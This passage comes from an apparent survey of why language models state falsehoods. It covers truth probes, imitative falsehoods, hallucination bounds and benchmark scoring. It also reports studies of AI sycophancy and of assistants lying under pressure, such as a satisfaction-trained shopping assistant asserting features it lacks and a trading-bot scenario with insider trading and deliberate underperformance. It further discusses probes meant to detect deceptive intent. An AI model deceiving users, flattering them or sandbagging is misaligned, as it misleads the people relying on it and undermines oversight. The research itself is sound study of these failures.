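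Models rarely held an answer they did not give on two of the three sets of questions tested. When the probe and the output disagreed, at least one was usually unsure. The probe's main advantage was that its confidence matched its accuracy better than the output's did. On yes-or-no questions from web searches, the probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than the output. On science questions, GPT-J's probe was right 88.6% of the time and its output was right 84.1% of the time.

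The third set, of true and false statements, had many more confident disagreements. For GPT-J, the probe was right on 71.0% of the statements and the output on 50.4%. A model that gives nearly every statement the same answer, as Qwen3-0.6B did, would also be expected to score close to 50%. Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed this result in particular.

The output also contained information that the probe missed. When Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, with weights chosen on separate questions, accuracy on science questions rose to 90.5%. The probe and the output seem to draw on partly different computations, each of which works better on some questions. So we shouldn't treat the probe as the model's real opinion and the output as a distortion of it.

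The comparison also favours the probe because it learns from labelled examples of the task, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two of the sets, and trailed it by 1.7 on the third.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) report more favourable evidence in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. The probe read the activations at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, where the signal was strongest. In some cases, using the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where Mistral 7B usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, and on questions where right and wrong answers were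 about equally frequent. It made little difference on questions the model mostly got right.

These gains look larger than they would on an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers grouped the questions by how the model had failed. A model's usual answer is bound to do badly on questions chosen because its usual answer is wrong. Still, the probe had to find a correct answer among many wrong ones, and it often did. (It was less useful on new kinds of task, where probes trained elsewhere rarely beat the output probabilities.)

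Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict how a model would fail. The probes were quite good at detecting questions on which the model would give many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at detecting questions on which it would keep giving the same wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on two kinds of error. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together. This error comes from a strong association with Obama, as would a correct statement about where he studied or worked. If the person is unknown, the model has no such association and names a city more or less at random. The researchers distinguished the two kinds of error by blocking attention to the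 person's name and measuring how much the prediction changed.

In Llama 3 8B, a probe separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. The output probability scored 0.86 and 0.49. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The probe did a little better on associated errors than that conclusion suggests, since the output probability was no better than chance on them. But if the model usually had "Honolulu" stored when it confidently answered "Chicago", one would expect the probe to score higher than 0.69.

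### Rare facts and difficult recall

The best remaining candidates for hidden knowledge are rare facts that a model has read but can't readily produce. Most studies can't confirm that the model read the fact, but *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) could, because it used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. For subjects that appear only once in that data, a probe separated right from wrong answers 84% of the time, while the model answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score about 50% on the probe's task and less on the multiple-choice questions. The gap narrowed in larger models.

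Ye and colleagues got stronger evidence by also testing the probes on new information. On questions about material in the training data, the probes scored between 71% and 83%, depending on the model and the source. On questions about events after the model's release, they scored between 51% and 64%. If the probes had relied only on the style of the answers, they should have scored about the same on both. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers had removed every new question that any of their models could answer.

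*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without using activations. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, the model had to say where Oasis played their first gig and also which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

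The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The definitions widen this gap, since a fact counts as encoded after one success and as unknown after one failure. The passage may also contain clues that help the model guess. But when the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. So the test for encoding does seem to identify facts the models have stored.

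Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no reasoning, using the same four types of question as the 1,000-sample experiment. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 45.7% to 55.4%, so extra computation helps even if the text is meaningless. The content of the reasoning also helps. When the researchers switched reasoning off and gave the model a short list of related facts from its earlier reasoning, it recovered most of the benefit, even though they had removed any statement that linked the answer to the question. However, false statements in the reasoning make a false answer more likely.

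Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can recall only in the right context. This fits the evidence from rare facts well. It would also mean that the 40% gap depends heavily on the prompts used to measure it. The output probabilities in that experiment came from models answering immediately. If a few related facts in the prompt would have made "Volvo Buses" a likely answer, then Gemma's knowledge of the bus was hard to recall, but it could have been found in the outputs as well as the activations.

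## Why does a good predictor of text state falsehoods?

Even a model that could recall everything it had stored would output falsehoods, because next-token prediction rewards it for repeating common mistakes about as often as people make them and for filling gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses. Both effects are present before any post-training.

### Matching the majority

Suppose 70% of the documents that answer some question give a popular misconception and 30% give the truth. A model predicts these answers best by matching those proportions, which gives it an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives the truth a probability of 95% has an average loss of 3.05 bits, so training would push it back towards 70/30.

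A model can get below 0.88 bits by learning which writers are wrong. Suppose three quarters of the documents come from casual websites, where 90% repeat the misconception, and a quarter come from reference works, where 10% do. Overall, 70% of documents still repeat it. A model that adjusts its prediction to the kind of source averages 0.47 bits. This saves 0.41 bits per document, whereas correcting the writers adds more than 2. The same incentive may lead models to represent personas and to track whether the surrounding text is true.

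If someone then types the question with no other context, the model has little to base its prediction on except the overall proportions. If it gives a misconception a probability of 70%, a program that always picks the most likely answer will output that misconception every time.

### Questions that people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high probability under the model's training text. The paper contrasts this with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), which was wrong because GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough. A larger model that fits its training text better should make fewer mistakes like that one but produce more imitative falsehoods.

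TruthfulQA tests this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. The best model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

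Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model just answered that you smash a mirror. A middle-sized one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

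As the mirror answers suggest, some of this trend comes from the lenient definition, since small models got credit for answers that contained no information. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't score by being vague. (None of the models did significantly better there than random guessing.)

Lin and colleagues' choice of questions is another possible problem. For 437 of them, they had discarded any candidate that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which was bound to lower that model's score. However, the GPT-Neo/J models played no part in the selection and showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions didn't cause their errors. Imitation is the most plausible explanation for much of the trend, at least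 in models of that period.

### What became of the trend

The trend did not carry over to later assistants. Lin and colleagues had expected scale to help if developers combined it with fine-tuning or better prompts, and they seem to have been right. In January 2025, the benchmark's creators released a version with two options per question. They judged in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance.

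They had replaced the old multiple-choice version because of a flaw that Alex Turner described in *Gaming TruthfulQA*. A simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on it using only features of the answers. Models scored about the same on the old and new versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on those features. The new version still has some of the same weakness. *Judging by the Cover* had to discard 314 of the new version's 790 answer pairs to get a set on which surface cues predicted the right answer little better than chance.

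An assistant's high score on TruthfulQA doesn't show that pretraining has stopped rewarding imitation. The score reflects both the model's size and its post-training, and the questions have been public since 2021, so newer models were probably trained on discussions of them. The test may also measure more than imitation. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues translated it into four more languages and tested 12 open models, which did best in English and worst in Basque. There is far less text in Basque than in English, so some of the extra errors may come from a weaker command of the language rather than from misconceptions in Basque text.

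### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

Models also imitate mistakes in their prompts, and researchers can observe this layer by layer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models a series of labelled examples, up to 40 for most models, followed by a new item to classify. In the misleading prompts, they swapped the labels consistently. For instance, they marked every positive film review "negative" and every negative one "positive".

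GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after 40 examples with swapped labels than after 40 with correct labels. Its errors partly followed the swap. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label that matched the swap about twice as often as it did without any examples.

Halawi and colleagues then read provisional answers from each layer, as in the experiment with conflicting biographies. In the early layers, the answers were about equally accurate whether the labels were correct or swapped. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged sharply at around layers 13 and 14, and accuracy with swapped labels then fell. Averaged over 14 tasks, the full model was right 37.4% of the time with swapped labels. Removing everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

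Much of the damage came from a few attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens. Some heads in the later layers attend to the labels of similar examples and make those labels more likely. Using a toy task, the researchers identified five such heads, about 1% of the total. Removing them closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and swapped labels on the 14 real tasks, while removing five random heads barely helped.

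GPT-J is the most striking case. The same kind of cut raised accuracy from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though the GPT-NeoX gain is within the margin of error. In Llama 2 7B, however, the first 19 layers alone did better than the full model on all 14 tasks. Stopping early often helped a little even after correct examples, so part of the effect does not come from imitating errors.

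Consistently swapped labels could be seen as a new convention that the model has correctly learned, rather than as falsehoods. When Halawi and colleagues gave models misleading examples of labelled film reviews, the middle layers did better than chance with the labels "Positive" and "Negative" but not with "A" and "B", so they were using the ordinary meanings of the words. The final answer still follows the prompt's convention, which makes it the better prediction of the next token. "Overthinking" is a fair name if the goal is a true answer, but the later layers improve the result by the standard of the training objective.

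A 2023 follow-up found the same pattern in another model, BLOOM-560M, using a trained version of the layer-by-layer readout. The conflicting biographies are loosely similar, since their effect on GPT-2 XL also appeared in the later layers. All of these models are small by current standards, and the pattern may differ in the largest ones.

### Facts that the text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala (2023) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor should invent details such as birthdays even if its training text contains no errors. Imitation can't explain these inventions, because the wrong dates aren't mistakes that many writers have repeated.

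No rule can determine arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a model has read 1,000 documents, each stating one such fact, and 400 of these facts appeared only once. About 40% of further documents would then state a fact that isn't in the first 1,000, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If so many facts turned up just once, many others have probably not turned up yet.

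Now suppose the model is calibrated, which here means that the things it generates with a given probability turn up in real text about that often. It should then generate unfamiliar facts about 40% of the time. It has no way to tell which unfamiliar lunches really took place, and there are vastly more possible lunches than actual ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In outline, the result is

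hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The number of facts that appear only once in the text is a measure of how many facts the text left out, and the model has to guess at the ones left out. The bound does not imply that models get the facts they have seen once wrong, since it would still hold if a model memorised all of them.

This pressure does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of published articles usually appear in several places, so the invented references that chatbots became notorious for need another explanation, such as limited model capacity.

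### Why generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise this result by linking it to a simpler task, which is to look at a text and judge whether it is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Build a test in which half of the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. The language model can take this test if we count it as accepting any text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

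err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The miscalibration δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and how often those texts really occur.

If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it must sometimes generate it. If the model rejects valid texts, those texts still make up some share of real writing, and a calibrated model must give the same share of its probability to the texts it rejects. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that share must go to errors.

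If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, the best the model can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies all the valid items and none of the errors, which makes err_iiv one half. It accepts no texts, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

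A further theorem covers questions and allows the answer "I don't know", and it again links errors to facts seen once. If 20% of the birthdays in a set of training examples appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With a billion examples, the correction terms reduce this bound to about 19%, minus any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can come close to the bound, so it can't be made much stronger.

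Training favours guessing over "I don't know" for the same reason it favours repeating misconceptions: it predicts the text in fewer bits. Suppose the text always goes on to give a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates needs 8.5 bits for the right one. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates needs 15.2 bits. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't solve this, because the model would learn how often writers say they don't know something, regardless of whether the model itself has the information.

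Some errors occur because the form in which a model receives text makes a task hard, rather than because of misconceptions or missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

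### How far the argument reaches

The bound applies to calibrated models, and developers can make a model that isn't calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common view. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But Kalai and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated, because a small adjustment to the probabilities would remove the relevant kind of miscalibration and lower the loss. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

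The earlier theorem also assumes regularity, which means, roughly, that no fact the model hasn't seen is much more likely to be true than the other unseen facts. This is reasonable for birthdays but less so for someone's native language, which a model can often guess from the person's name. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without this assumption, the original bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough. The paper also derives new bounds, so it refines the theory more than it refutes it.

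Models also get wrong some facts that their training text contains. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so it doesn't show how much of a real model's error rate comes from poor recall.

### Telling a guess from an imitation

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Such varying answers suggest that the model has no belief about the date. An imitative falsehood should be much more stable. When Lin and colleagues paraphrased their questions, truthfulness scores hardly changed.

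More training text also affects the two kinds of error differently. More text about a person can supply a birthday missing from the earlier text, but more text of the same kind about mirrors only helps the model estimate more precisely how popular the superstition is.

Only imitation could be a case of true belief with untruthful output. The model might represent the superstition as false and output it anyway, or it might have absorbed the superstition as true. When the model doesn't know a birthday, it has no true belief to withhold. It may still be dishonest in the sense of *Truthful AI*, because it asserts a date that it doesn't believe. It fails to express its uncertainty, which probes can often detect. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict between such findings and their theorem, because even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its only goal is to predict text.

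Some wrong answers fit none of these descriptions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an incorrect answer need not be a random guess, and that an answer marked wrong may be correct but missing from the answer key. The "Chicago" error about Obama's birthplace, for example, is neither a random guess nor a widespread misconception.

### Exams with no credit for "I don't know"

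Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a hundred questions where a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns about ten points and abstaining earns none. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

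Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with 60% confidence would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with 80% confidence would gain 0.2. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but a model can adapt to them only if the prompt states them. With the scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than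 o4-mini.

One simple way to reduce hallucinations is to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. When Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered every SimpleQA question this way, all four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use the method.

This is good evidence about what the tests reward, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem they cause. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. The tests matter if developers select and train models to do well on them. If grading is a large part of the explanation, hallucination rates should fall when developers start to care about a score that penalises errors.

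### Hallucination rates in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes such a score, based on 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The score runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that is wrong as often as it is right, and there is no penalty for abstaining. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

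The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained. The lowest rate fell from 17% in April 2026 to 4% by November, for Gemini 4 Argon. The next lowest was 11%, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%. But in June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) repeated figures from the same test that put its hallucination rate at 86%. Together, these figures imply that it answered about 37% of all the questions incorrectly. GLM-5.2, an open model, had a hallucination rate of 28%. Such large differences between models of the same period suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how often a model guesses.

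The ranking in the November results depends heavily on how wrong answers are scored. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable therefore ranks above Carbon on accuracy alone, but below it when a point is subtracted for each wrong answer.

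A low hallucination rate can also come from abstaining too often. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can avoid hallucination by never answering, so the important measure is how many questions it can still answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% but was not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

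## Why do assistants say what they represent as false?

An assistant can give a false answer even when it has the right one. One cause is pretraining, since a model that predicts text well will continue mistaken text with more mistakes. Post-training can also reward answers for pleasing people, and it makes models follow instructions, some of which amount to requests for something false.

### Paying for agreement

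In preference training, developers often use people's choices between pairs of answers to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

They then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

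old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose raters can't tell which of two answers is true, and 55% of the time they choose the one that agrees with their own view. The reward model learns to score the agreeable answer 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of that answer by e^4, or about 55, so an assistant that was equally likely to give either answer before training would then give the agreeable one 98% of the time. If the raters could check the facts, and being true added 0.3 to an answer's score, the assistant would give a true but unwelcome answer 88% of the time. The reward model learns what raters think is good, much as the human simulator learns what a person would conclude about the diamond.

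Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in data that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to predict which response people preferred. The regression predicted the preferred response in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so the features captured most of what such a model could learn. Other things being equal, people preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs.

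That result made human preferences the standard explanation for sycophancy, and two papers from November 2026 qualify it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including the one from 2023, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A general preference for agreement is not in itself a preference for flattery, because users who are right should get agreement.

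The other paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), compares preference data with the example responses that developers use earlier, for instruction tuning. It scores both by how strongly they align with a direction for sycophancy in the model's activations. The two scored about the same, and preference data scored higher only for OLMo 3. Some sycophancy may come from the example responses. But preference training responds to the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which an average over the data can hide. As the arithmetic above shows, even a small difference can be enough to produce sycophancy.

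Giving in to a user also isn't always dishonest. If an expert disagrees with an uncertain model, the disagreement is evidence, and a model that changes its answer may have changed its estimate too. To show that a model states what it represents as false, we need a separate measure of what it represents. Truth probes have had limited success at this, perhaps partly because post-training makes sycophantic lies look less like other falsehoods.

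### A shopping assistant trained on satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback training changes a model's beliefs or only the link between its beliefs and its claims. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In the paper's simulated marketplace, an assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as 5G, choose among three products. The customer can see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or left the question open.

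They compared Llama models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, a customer who was told before training that the feature was present could be 73% sure that the assistant had information to support the claim. After training, they could be only 39% sure, barely more than the 33% they would assume without asking. Satisfaction still rose, and more than 80% of responses received the top rating.

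In the middle row, the assistant is mostly bluffing. It had no information about the feature but asserted it anyway, as a model does when its graders reward guessing. In the last row, the assistant comes closer to saying what it represents as false, because the prompt contained the correct information.

To measure the model's beliefs separately, Liang and colleagues put the same matter to it as a multiple-choice question and recorded p, the probability it gave to the statement being true. They compared this with y, which is 1 if the assistant told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it said that it was false. Their "Bullshit Index" is

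1 − |the correlation between p and y|

Suppose the model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always stated the opposite of its belief would also have an index near 0, because its statements would still depend on its beliefs. The sign of the correlation distinguishes that model from an honest one.

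Training raised the index by about 0.29. A related measure of how strongly the assistant's claims were associated with its information fell from 0.58 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This is good evidence that the link between belief and claim can weaken without the beliefs becoming much less accurate. However, the study took the model's "belief" from another output, its answer to a different question, and not from its activations, so the result fits the behavioural standard of belief better than the internal one.

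The setting was also unusually favourable to deception, because the training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could find out whether the claims were true. On a broader test of 100 kinds of assistant, the same training increased each of four kinds of misleading language by only about 8% to 10%.

One of those kinds is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by mentioning a fund's strong past returns and omitting its high risks. In the marketplace, a palter lowered the value of the customer's eventual purchase by 0.49 on the researchers' scale before approval training and by 0.89 afterwards, more than an unsupported claim did. A palter passes both tests in *Truthful AI* because each sentence can match the world and the model's beliefs. Measures that check one statement at a time will therefore miss some of the effects of approval training.

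### Rewarding accuracy instead

Feedback can also make models more truthful. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions made it more truthful on the rest, and the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' test fell steeply during 2026. The underlying models also improved, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from post-training, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training always makes models less truthful.

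Calibration is similar. GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, but a suitable reward would favour calibration. Suppose a model states a confidence c and receives a penalty of (1 − c)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.4 when it states 1 and 0.24 when it states 0.6, which is the lowest possible. The difficulty, as with exact-match checks, is that somebody has to know which answers were right.

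### Belief, pressure and statement

Developers can detect flattery by watching a model's behavior, and correct it with further training. It is harder to tell whether a model would knowingly say something false if it had a reason to. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, measures this by comparing a model's answers under pressure with the beliefs it expresses in reply to neutral questions.

Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, a correct value, neutral questions about it, and a "pressure prompt" in which honesty conflicts with some other aim. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt:

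- *known facts:* the situation gives the model a reason to misstate something widely documented
- *provided facts:* private instructions supply the facts and encourage a false account of them
- *doubling down:* the model has already output a falsehood and must now confirm or correct it
- *fabricated statistics:* the task invites false or altered numbers
- *continuations:* the model has to extend a draft that contains falsehoods
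- *disinformation:* the request is for misleading material

Another language model reads each reply and records which value of the proposition, if any, the reply asserts. A program then compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated verdict 86.4% of the time, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

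The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive, or had no consistent belief, in at least 27%. The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the lie rate, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

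Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This seems to fit the combined view that larger models hold truer beliefs and state them less faithfully. But these assistants come from several companies, each with its own post-training, and Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to capability. Larger models also tend to follow instructions better, so if a prompt asks for a press release that denies a problem, a more capable assistant may simply be better at writing it.

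A second question is whether the models meant to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that conflicts with the speaker's belief and is intended to deceive, but their procedure checks only for the conflict. They rely on scenarios in which a reader could plausibly be misled, and don't test for intent in each case. They report that models often acknowledged having lied when asked afterwards.

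Such confessions are weaker evidence than they seem, at least from some models. When Cooney asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B a series of yes-or-no questions about itself, it answered that it had a hidden objective, although nobody had trained one into it.

### Probes for the intention to deceive

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect deceptive intent directly with a linear probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which pair the same factual sentence with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. Goldowsky-Dill's team supplied the sentence themselves and left out the activations at the last five tokens. For a sentence about the blue whale, the training data include the activations for "The blue whale is the..." but not for the next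 word, which could be "largest" or "smallest". The probe can therefore learn which instruction came before the sentence, but not whether the sentence is true.

The researchers then tested the probe on more elaborate deception. In one scenario, a model playing a trading bot receives an illicit tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model has a reason to underperform on a test. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both kinds of scenario, even though it was trained on sentences about whales.

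The reported detection rate on a role-playing test was at least 96%, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney could reproduce this rate only by copying a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from individual token scores, whereas the described method used the average score for each reply. With the threshold corrected, the rate was 73.2%. Changing the threshold can greatly change how many lies a detector catches, even if it still ranks replies well.

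Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. They also tried 23 other pairs of instructions, each written for a particular type of deception or as a control. The table gives the AUROC for some of the sets.

| Test | Original instructions | Best-matched instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model told outright to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
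| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column shows an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best instructions for each set after seeing the results. A single pair of instructions chosen in advance averaged 0.721. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choices of layer and training facts each explained less than 3%.

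A probe trained on part of a test set scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore nearly always differed between the deceptive and honest replies, though the difference could have been in topic or tone. It is harder to find a single direction that tracks deception in every setting. The score of 0.374 is worse than chance, which would make sense if the probe partly tracked compliance, because under pressure the prompt encourages the lie and the honest reply goes against it. Von Klinski and colleagues later found the same confusion between deception and compliance in most of the probes they tried.

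The probe's performance can also depend heavily on the prompt that comes before the answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill's method separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 when the true answers followed an ordinary instruction and the false ones followed a description of a character who denies facts. When von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer after the same description, the AUROC fell to 0.44. Other researchers found that such probes raise false alarms on fiction and innocent role-play.

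Part of the problem is in the labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes that use "the instruction was deceptive" as a stand-in for "the model lied". If both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree at a rate of

½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d is how often the model lies under each instruction. A model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive gives a rate of 77.5%, so more than a fifth of the labels are wrong. If the model always obeys, the rate is 100%, but then nothing in the data separates lying from having received a deceptive instruction, and a probe may learn either. On replies that the model wrote itself, in a game where it could lie, these probes did not rank the actual lies consistently.

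### Beliefs that training put there

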